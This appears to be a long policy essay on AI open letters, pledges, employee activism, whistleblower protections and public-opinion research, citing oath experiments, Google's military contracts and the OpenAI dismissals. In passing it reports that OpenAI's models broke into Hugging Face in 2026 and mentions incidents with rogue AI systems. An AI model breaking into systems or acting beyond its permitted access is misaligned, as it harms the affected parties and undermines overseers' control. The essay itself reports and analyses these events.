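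How well an oath works depends heavily on its wording. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who earned money in an online task and then reported their earnings for tax. Ten of the oaths raised the share of income people reported by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved tax evasion. Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, explains that the best oath named the exact act, reporting the final income from the task honestly. The 11 oaths that failed mostly concerned moral character, such as "I am an honest person", or vague duties to society. Experts had not predicted which oaths would work best, so people who draft pledges should be wary of their intuition.

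These participants were alone at their computers. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) suggests that appeals to morality might work better in public declarations. The experiment did not test this, but if it is true, it would help some of the pledges about AI.

An oath may also do little when people think breaking it will hurt nobody. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath to tell the truth greatly reduced lies that harmed the other player, but had almost no effect on lies that benefited both. Similarly, someone who has promised not to build a powerful AI system may feel free to build it if they later become convinced that it would help everyone.

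### What makes a pledge stronger

The best-supported advice is that a pledge should name a specific act, such as "I will not work on autonomous weapons," which rules out certain jobs. A specific promise is harder to reinterpret when keeping it becomes difficult. Someone who signs a vague pledge, such as "I will develop AI responsibly," can decide later what counts as responsible.

The evidence for making names public comes mainly from Iowa City, where only the public promise worked. There is even less evidence for deadlines. Pallak's and Chou's teams each set a period for the promise, but neither compared it with an open-ended promise. The argument for a deadline is mostly practical. Without one, someone who has promised to give money away can always say they will do it next year.

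Both encouraging results come from settings where someone measured what people did. The researchers in Iowa City read the meters, and the volunteer centre kept timecards. This checking may matter as much as the promise, and the same promises might have achieved less without it.

### Personal pledges about AI

Few people have made personal promises about AI that would pass all these tests. Scott Santens, who has campaigned full-time for universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) since 2013, launched *The AI Pledge for Humanity* in April 2026. In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*, he complains that AI leaders keep predicting a need for such payments while doing almost nothing to bring them about.

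The pledge's "founding signatories" promise some of their income or wealth to basic income projects or campaigns, and its website publishes their names. Everyone else can sign a petition in support.

Santens describes the first tier as "a public, named, specific commitment". It is public and named, but signers need only promise to "invest meaningfully" from their AI-related earnings, and they don't have to state an amount. Of the 108 entries on the list, 14 include a percentage of income, ranging from 0.25% to 90%. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, states no amount. Neither does Moshe Vardi, who signed the Pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line. The pledge sets no payment deadline and names nobody to check that signers have paid.

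Self-selection is a problem too. Five of the 14 people who state a percentage name an organisation that they founded or run, including Santens, who promises 5% of gross income. They would probably have supported those organisations without the pledge, just as the keen households in the example would have saved energy anyway. The pledge may still bring in new money from other signers, but the list doesn't show how much.

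Signing a pledge is a poor test of whether someone has backed up their support for basic income. Santens wants readers to send the pledge to technology leaders who praise basic income without backing it up, with the message "If you won't sign it, we know what your belief is worth." Sam Altman is not on the list of signers, but he put $14 million of his own money into a three-year basic income trial, and Santens counts him as a rare exception. Taken literally, the message would apply to Altman but not to a signer who never gave any money. Asking how much each person has given would be fairer.

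The petition takes thirty seconds to sign, and people who can't afford to give money commit only their "voices". Signing it is closer to clicking "Like" than to making a stronger pledge. But the petition's purpose is to pressure wealthier people, so it makes more sense to judge it as an open letter.

AI leaders have made much larger promises about their own wealth. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman joined the Giving Pledge, whose more than 240 signatories promise most of their wealth to charity. It also reports that critics see little oversight of whether signatories follow through. Signatories may keep the promise through their wills, so it can be impossible to show during their lifetimes that they have broken it. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). A stated percentage is easier to check than a promise to "invest meaningfully"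 if outsiders can find out how much the person owns and gives.

The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) lists 97 confirmed signatories to its *Oxford Open Letter on AI*. They express support for human dignity, truthfulness and care for the natural world, and promise to give "serious attention" to the moral reasoning behind their technical choices. If conscience conflicts with the demands of their profession, they "will exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience". An engineer who said nothing about a dangerous product could claim to have been exercising wisdom, so this promise seems hard to break. The signatories also acknowledge that people differ widely in their power to speak out, which is considerate towards junior staff but weakens the promise further.

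The letter is the preamble to a shorter text, OCTAI's *Oxford Oath for AI Practitioners*, which is still a public draft. People will take the oath "in the presence of these witnesses", so they will have an audience, unlike people who sign a web form. The promises include approaching work with humility and building with restraint, and they resemble the oaths about moral character that failed in the tax experiment.

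That comparison is a little unfair, because OCTAI is meant to shape how people understand their vocation over a whole career, and an online task lasting a few minutes can't test that. Still, the drafters could add a promise about a specific act and keep the rest. They already ask practitioners to "demonstrate honesty" in describing their work. They could also ask them to promise never to leave a failed safety test out of a report, and colleagues could then notice if someone did.

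### Elon Musk and the Pause letter

Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the Pause letter, registered his new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced it in July.

The letter was a request to AI labs and did not commit its signers to anything, so Musk had not broken a promise. But as the owner of a lab, he was now among the people it addressed.

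xAI does not seem to have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 during the six-month pause the letter requested. It released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, and Grok scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. A lab could fully comply with the letter's central request and still spend those months hiring researchers, buying chips and training a weaker model.

The stronger complaint is that Musk acted against the letter's reasoning. The letter warned of an "out-of-control race", and he added a competitor to that race by founding xAI. Whatever he believed about the danger, he also had a commercial interest in a halt, because it would have held OpenAI at the level of GPT-4 while xAI caught up.

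People who ask for a joint pause and carry on working when it doesn't happen have a reasonable defence. In an assurance game, a company pauses only if it expects the others to pause too, and someone can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. The defence works well for a signer who already worked at an AI lab and stayed there. It works less well for Musk, who started a new lab and so added a competitor to the field he had asked to pause.

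So founding xAI broke no promise, but it was hard to reconcile with what Musk had asked of others. The case is weak evidence on whether signing changes behaviour, since nobody knows what he would have done if he hadn't signed. If the letter had asked each signer to promise not to found, fund or join a new AI lab for six months, Musk would have had to delay xAI to keep his word. Such a letter would probably also have attracted far fewer signatures.

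## How letters and principles set norms among AI developers

AI developers sometimes follow a letter or set of principles they never signed because their colleagues have come to expect it of them. Such an expectation is a norm, meaning that members of a group share a view of how to behave, and approve of people who comply and disapprove of those who don't.

The best-known account of how norms spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). It describes three stages in how states adopt norms. First, a few committed people persuade states to adopt a new norm. If enough do, a "norm cascade" follows, in which the rest join largely because they want to look respectable. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, often because it has become part of laws and professional training. A cascade seldom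 starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm. By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and more than 120 signed a treaty banning them that December.

A norm's effect also depends on which states adopt it. A ban on mines achieves little if the countries that make and use them do not join, and the same is true of a norm about advanced AI without the few frontier companies.

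Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest testing whether a norm exists by checking whether those who break it feel they must explain themselves. When the United States explained why it still needed landmines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them, because otherwise it would have had no need to explain.

### The Asilomar Principles

The Asilomar Principles of January 2017 quickly gained respected supporters. By August 2018, research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The announcement also lists "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts" as signatories. That description is generous, since the list in the institute's *AI Principles* has 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people.

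Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, then led a resolution supporting the principles, which attracted 73 sponsors. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly passed it on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August. The resolution's text, published as the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), supports the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The resolution is not a law and did not require developers to do anything differently, which probably helps explain why the Senate's vote was unanimous.

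In 2023 the Assembly passed nearly the same resolution again, by 74 votes to 0. A California Assembly committee called the new text "virtually identical" to the old one and considered it as relevant as ever, even though "several lifetimes" had passed in technology. The Senate sent it to the judiciary committee that August, the last step listed in Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023). ChatGPT had been available for nine months by then, but legislators were still endorsing the 2017 wording without saying what it required of ChatGPT's developer.

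Developers treat the principles very differently. One principle says that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon said the company was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. If he is right, Anthropic broke this principle but had a justification for doing so. Several companies' leaders endorsed pacing the same month. So developers evidently still recognise a norm against racing, even while they race.

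Another principle requires strict safety and control measures for AI that improves itself. Frontier companies now use AI for much of their own research, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said the tools for deliberately slowing this work did not exist. Without those tools, companies probably cannot control the work as strictly as the principle requires.

Developers may ignore the principle calling for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency more thoroughly than any other. Leading companies routinely keep their training methods secret, and few of their peers still seem to expect an explanation for the secrecy.

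Companies have done better on the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in the outside evaluator METR to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). This was only one investigation, the incident was too public to hide, and OpenAI later dismissed its main technical contact with METR.

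### Google's promise not to build weapons

The principles also oppose an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They don't specify who should prevent it. Google's staff won a much more specific promise in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

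The list led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later that year, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner, a research scientist, tried to stop a later military deal and then resigned.

In 2018 the Future of Life Institute organised a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Its signers promised not to help develop, make, sell or use such weapons, and not to support anyone who did. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its co-founders, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, also signed, as did Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist. The pledge was about the signers' own conduct, whereas the 2015 open letter asked governments for a ban.

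Google weakened its promise in steps. On 4 February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. By April 2026 it had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and had supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. At the end of that month it agreed to let the military use Gemini in classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, interpreted the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

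Hassabis told staff that Google's principles had not changed. The company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner replies that this is not a principle, because people adopt principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. Turner seems right about what Google gave up. The new test can still rule out some projects, and Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But Google can't weigh the harms of uses it doesn't know about, and a classified contract for any lawful purpose gives it little chance to find out.

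Whether signers have broken the pledge depends on what "support" means. They could argue that selling a general-purpose model to an army contributes no more to autonomous weapons than selling it electricity, though the comparison is weak because a model might choose the targets. Turner answers that Google is building the best AI it can for a military that wants such weapons, after giving up its right to restrict how the military uses it, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". Still, in 2018 most people imagined a company deciding whether to build a weapon, and the pledge's wording leaves unclear what obligations a supplier of general-purpose AI has. Turner thinks signers who stay should explain how this fits the pledge, or say openly that they no longer hold to it.

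Dean left Google in the summer of 2026. Turner credits him with honouring the pledge but notes that no public information links his departure to the contract.

Respected colleagues outside Google could have asked the signers for an explanation, but few did publicly. In February 2026, as the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for unrestricted terms, Turner attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its founder, Stuart Russell, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. From the stage, he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". The audience almost unanimously favoured, by a show of hands, a statement supporting Anthropic, which was resisting the pressure. The organisation promised to poll its members. Turner says it never did, and no statement followed. He is a disappointed campaigner giving his own version, but if his account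 is accurate, even the norm's most prominent defenders hesitated when defending it meant opposing the US government.

### The power to leave

Employees have leverage that outside experts lack, because a company depends on their work. The clearest case is from November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter that won Sam Altman's return after the board had dismissed him. They could threaten to leave without risking unemployment because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had taken part in the dismissal, also signed.

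With this letter, OpenAI's staff, many of whom expected to sell valuable shares, overruled a board that existed to put the company's mission above its profits. The letter had nothing to do with making AI safer. Employees' power can therefore weaken a safety arrangement as easily as strengthen one.

An employee letter's influence on a company depends less on how many people sign it than on how many would quit. Suppose a military contract is worth $300 million to a company, and each engineer who quits costs $3 million to replace. If 1,000 engineers sign a letter and each has a 1% chance of quitting, the company can expect to lose ten of them, at a cost of $30 million, and will probably take the contract. If the chance is 10%, it can expect to lose 100, at a cost of $300 million, and would gain nothing from the contract. A company that has seen earlier letters have no effect will assume the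 chance is 1%.

At Google, Turner similarly thought that a hundred research engineers quitting would not worry the company much, but that ten people who were very hard to replace might, and that Dean alone might be enough. Turner therefore collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition asking Dean to fight for them, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff who, according to Turner, never reported back.

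### Letters about military AI in 2026

In 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contract's limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with "We Will Not Be Divided", one of the largest employees' letters on military AI that year, which asked their own leaders to refuse the same demands. It had more than 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported it on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

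Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, as Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported. That Friday, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said protected those limits. Some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The staff did not stop the contract, but they and the customers made OpenAI explain itself, which is some evidence that a norm existed.

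When Anthropic refused the terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Employees of rival companies, including Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. A *New York Times* article that Turner quotes reported that the brief made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because they remembered that it had dropped Project Maven after protests and feared it might back out again. The 2018 letter was thus still affecting Google's negotiations eight years later, even though Google had dropped the policy that resulted from it.

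On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, less than 1% of Google's workforce.

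Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, said staff have less influence now because layoffs have made engineers easier to replace and companies hope AI will replace more of them. She also said that after 2018 Google shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. An engineer who left in protest would therefore have had few large AI companies to join except Anthropic.

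Some DeepMind staff have sought ways to influence the company without quitting. In May 2024, about 200 employees, or 5% of the division, asked the company to give up military contracts, Nover reports. Two years later, the division was selling to the Pentagon on wider terms. In May 2026, its workers in Britain began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier AI company, according to Nolan (2026). A union could bargain over such contracts repeatedly, and its members could strike without giving up their jobs.

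A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October and urged her colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Neither departure has made Google change the Pentagon contract.

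### "A Right to Warn"

People who stay at AI companies can report dangers that outsiders can't see, provided their employer doesn't punish them for it. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies.

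On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not illegal. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and DeepMind did not comment, TIME reported.

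The signers asked companies for four things, and companies and lawmakers have met some of them in part.

| Request | What followed |
|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no loss of earned shares for it | OpenAI dropped its policy, and Anthropic renounced such clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | OpenAI published a policy with an anonymous channel, and other companies disclosed less |
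| A culture in which staff may raise concerns openly, while protecting trade secrets | Hard to measure, and in dispute at OpenAI since October 2026 |
| No retaliation for making confidential risk information public after other routes fail | A bill in Congress would protect warnings to officials and employers, but it stops short of this |

The first request was the most successful. It was specific, the clause was embarrassing, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found no publicly reported case of retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic between the summer and autumn of 2025, although people who fear retaliation may also be afraid to report it.

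OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page version, which gives the company two working days to acknowledge a report and provides for later checks on whether the person who made it suffered retaliation. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy still doesn't make its promises legally binding beyond what the law already requires, or explain how staff can appeal.

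AIWI's *AI Companies* compares six developers and counts only OpenAI's full whistleblowing policy as public. None of the six publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign for publishing these policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report violations of the law or specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would give workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back with double back pay. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter (2025). "A Right to Warn" may have contributed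 to these efforts, but the revelations about OpenAI's contracts had already given lawmakers a reason to act.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. A week later the three published a four-page letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes both the letter and the company's account.

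OpenAI says an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but has not made the details public. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three disagree with OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replies, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says OpenAI objected to her accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her the access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter states that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

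Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Employees can care about safety and still mishandle secrets, and a company has to be able to act on a genuine leak. But OpenAI has given the public no example of a violation to compare with the researchers' fairly specific accounts. It could presumably describe at least the type of information involved without revealing the information.

Colleagues may become more cautious whichever account is true. Someone who works with outside evaluators now has to wonder which conversations might get them fired, and according to the letter, some employees are already afraid to speak. One insider at an AI company had earlier told AIWI in an anonymous survey that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels rather than losing their job, but three sudden dismissals could change that expectation.

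OpenAI insists that it did not dismiss anyone for speaking out, which also suggests that it recognises a norm against such dismissals. Turner publicly called Google's Pentagon contract "shameful" while working there, and later left by choice, so frontier companies seem to tolerate a good deal of open disagreement about policy. Employees take a greater risk when they share inside information with evaluators, who can't do their work without it.

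### The mathematicians' declarations

Mathematicians tried to set norms for AI companies in 2026, though most of them could not threaten to quit, as employees can. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving a problem is only a proxy for it. A correct proof that nobody learns from would satisfy the benchmark but add little to that understanding.

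Few people in mathematics are more respected than the medallists who proposed the norm, but the companies had strong reasons to ignore it, since a famous proof is excellent advertising. On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in an announcement titled *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026). The title seems to respond to the medallists, so they may have changed how OpenAI presents its results without changing which problems it works on.

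The thousands of signatories to a second text, the Leiden Declaration, hold that only humans should receive credit for mathematical results. OpenAI and Anthropic have not followed it. According to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

Mathematicians have had more success with disclosure in their own papers. Quanta Magazine reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Most authors need journals to accept their work and colleagues to hire them, so they have reason to care what other mathematicians expect. But OpenAI can publish a proof on its own website, and if a computer has checked it, mathematicians will have to accept the result whatever they think of how OpenAI obtained it.

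## What open letters do to public opinion

An open letter on AI may draw the public's attention to a subject they had ignored, change their beliefs about it, or make them more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a legislator. These effects don't always occur together. Someone could hear about the Pause letter on the radio and discuss it all day while thinking the danger is nonsense, and someone else could come to believe that AI may kill everyone but never mention it to a politician.

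Most of the evidence comes from tests of messages that resemble the letters. Researchers ask people whether they agree with a statement, or show them an article about extinction and record how their views change. The effect of an actual letter is much harder to measure because researchers cannot randomly assign who hears about it. The Pause letter also came out while people were getting to know ChatGPT, which could also have changed their views.

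### A poll that mentioned the Pause letter

The polling company YouGov came closest to measuring a letter's own effect. In April 2023 it asked 1,000 US adult citizens about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and randomly gave each person one of three wordings. Support for a pause was 57% when the question didn't mention the open letter. It was 61% when the question said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and cited their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% when it also gave the critics' case.

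Only about 330 people saw each wording, so chance could easily produce a gap of four points. The true effect could be anything from slightly negative to about eleven points. Many people in the first group had presumably heard of the letter already, so the poll tested the effect of a one-sentence reminder rather than the original news.

Earlier that month YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the same question about the letter, and 69% supported a pause. The drop to 61% may mean the letter's influence was fading, but respondents in the two polls had also answered different questions beforehand. Those in the first had just answered one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence.

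### How long the attention lasted

Struckman and Kupiec, the MIT students who interviewed signers of the Pause letter, call the public reaction to it "explosive", but add that only a few signers, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, became known to the public. Two months after the letter, CNN (2023) began its report on the extinction statement with "Human extinction. Think about that for a second."

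The two texts do not seem to have led many people to look for more information. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports very few web searches for "AI extinction" after either one. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Searches are an imperfect measure, since someone who has read an article about a letter may have no reason to search for it.

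The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of such risks, has a more direct measure. In each survey, it asks about 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many name AI unprompted. The table gives the results from its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, along with the main texts published between surveys.

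| Survey | Share who named AI | Texts published since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | Pause letter |
| April 2024 | 15% | Extinction statement |
| December 2025 | 24% | Superintelligence Statement |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% | Pro-Human AI Declaration, *Pacing the Frontier* |

The smallest rise came in the year of the extinction statement, and with samples this small it could be chance. In its report on the April 2023 survey, the Existential Risk Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT had caused the first increase. It thinks the latest one may be due to faster progress in AI and to that summer's incidents with rogue AI systems. The letters may have helped, for instance by giving journalists someone to quote when an incident happened, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of the events. The Observatory warns that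 some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% means little on its own.

### How many people agree

Polls on whether people agree with a letter are common, but they don't measure its effect, because people may have held the same view before anyone wrote it.

Poll results also depend on how the letter is described. Three days after YouGov finished its second poll, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on behalf of the think tank Rethink Priorities. They told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, and that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was 51% and opposition was 25%. Support was nine points lower than for YouGov's most balanced wording, though the two organisations also recruited and weighted their respondents differently. A majority,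 or close to it, supported a pause under all of these wordings.

On 2 and 3 June 2023, just after the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults. An estimated 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. But 68% said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, down from 71% in April. The statement and a great deal of news about AI appeared in the seven weeks between the surveys, so a change in worry could have had many causes, but a large effect on daily worry would probably have shown up.

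People's answers about extinction are also rather unstable. In YouGov's second poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers can't both reflect settled opinions, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that it will end. Naming a cause evidently makes people more worried, and YouGov and Rethink Priorities both named AI in their questions. When Elsey and Moss asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

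### Why some people disagreed with the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers. The resulting paper, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the comments of the 31% who disagreed under headings, and a comment could fall under several.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
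| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of those who put other problems first objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people gave this kind of answer more often than older people (43% versus 28%). The comparison was meant to convey the size of the risk, but it gave some readers their reason to disagree. It may have persuaded others, but nobody tested the statement without it.

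Several of the people who rejected the extinction warning still wanted somebody to monitor AI or feared what governments would do with it, so the 26% or 31% who disagreed are not all opponents of regulation. From the signers' point of view, the most common mistake was to treat "not yet" as a complete argument. One person concluded that the danger was far away because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. That was a reasonable thing to say about Siri in 2023, but it leaves out how long the preparations might take.

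### What changes when people hear the argument

Experiments show that a warning can change beliefs, at least for a few minutes. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI and extinction, 50 people per item, and asked them the same questions before and after. About half of those who saw items from the *Economist*, CNBC or CNN ranked AI higher among the causes of extinction afterwards, or named it for the first time, compared with about 30% for Fox News. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The study had no control group, and people who had just read about AI causing extinction would be expected to think of AI when asked about causes of extinction.

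Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford has a better design. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article on how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused on the dangers, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

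The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read no article. It also raised support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles raised support for regulation. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. People who read the hopeful article found it more credible and were more inclined to think regulation would work, which is a plausible reason to support it.

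Roniger's dissertation also measured whether people intended to act. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say that they would read more or start a conversation about AI risk within six months, but nobody checked whether the conversations took place. The study used only one article of each type, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Roniger found it hard to draw solid recommendations from the study and has acknowledged testing too many things at once.

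### The Harvard event

The most intensive presentation of the argument in any of these studies was an hour-long public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions. Soares and Kestin describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

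About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey also quoted the extinction statement word for word. Agreement with it rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

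People who already knew the subject changed their estimates least. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Two people are far too few to show that experts find the case unconvincing, but it makes sense that someone who had heard the arguments before would learn less from an hour of them.

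This audience was very different from the public. The typical attendee arrived thinking the chance of catastrophe was about 50%, while the median AI researcher in 2023 had said 5%. People who choose to attend an event about a book with that title are presumably more open to its message than people who don't. Attendees also knew what Soares hoped they would say when they answered the same questions again, and he was measuring the effect of his own talk. The study shows that the views of a friendly but not fully informed audience can move several points in an hour. It provides little evidence about hostile or bored audiences, and none about whether anybody still held the new view a month later.

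### Which messages make people want to act

Messages about extinction did worst when campaigners compared messages meant to get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. There were three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

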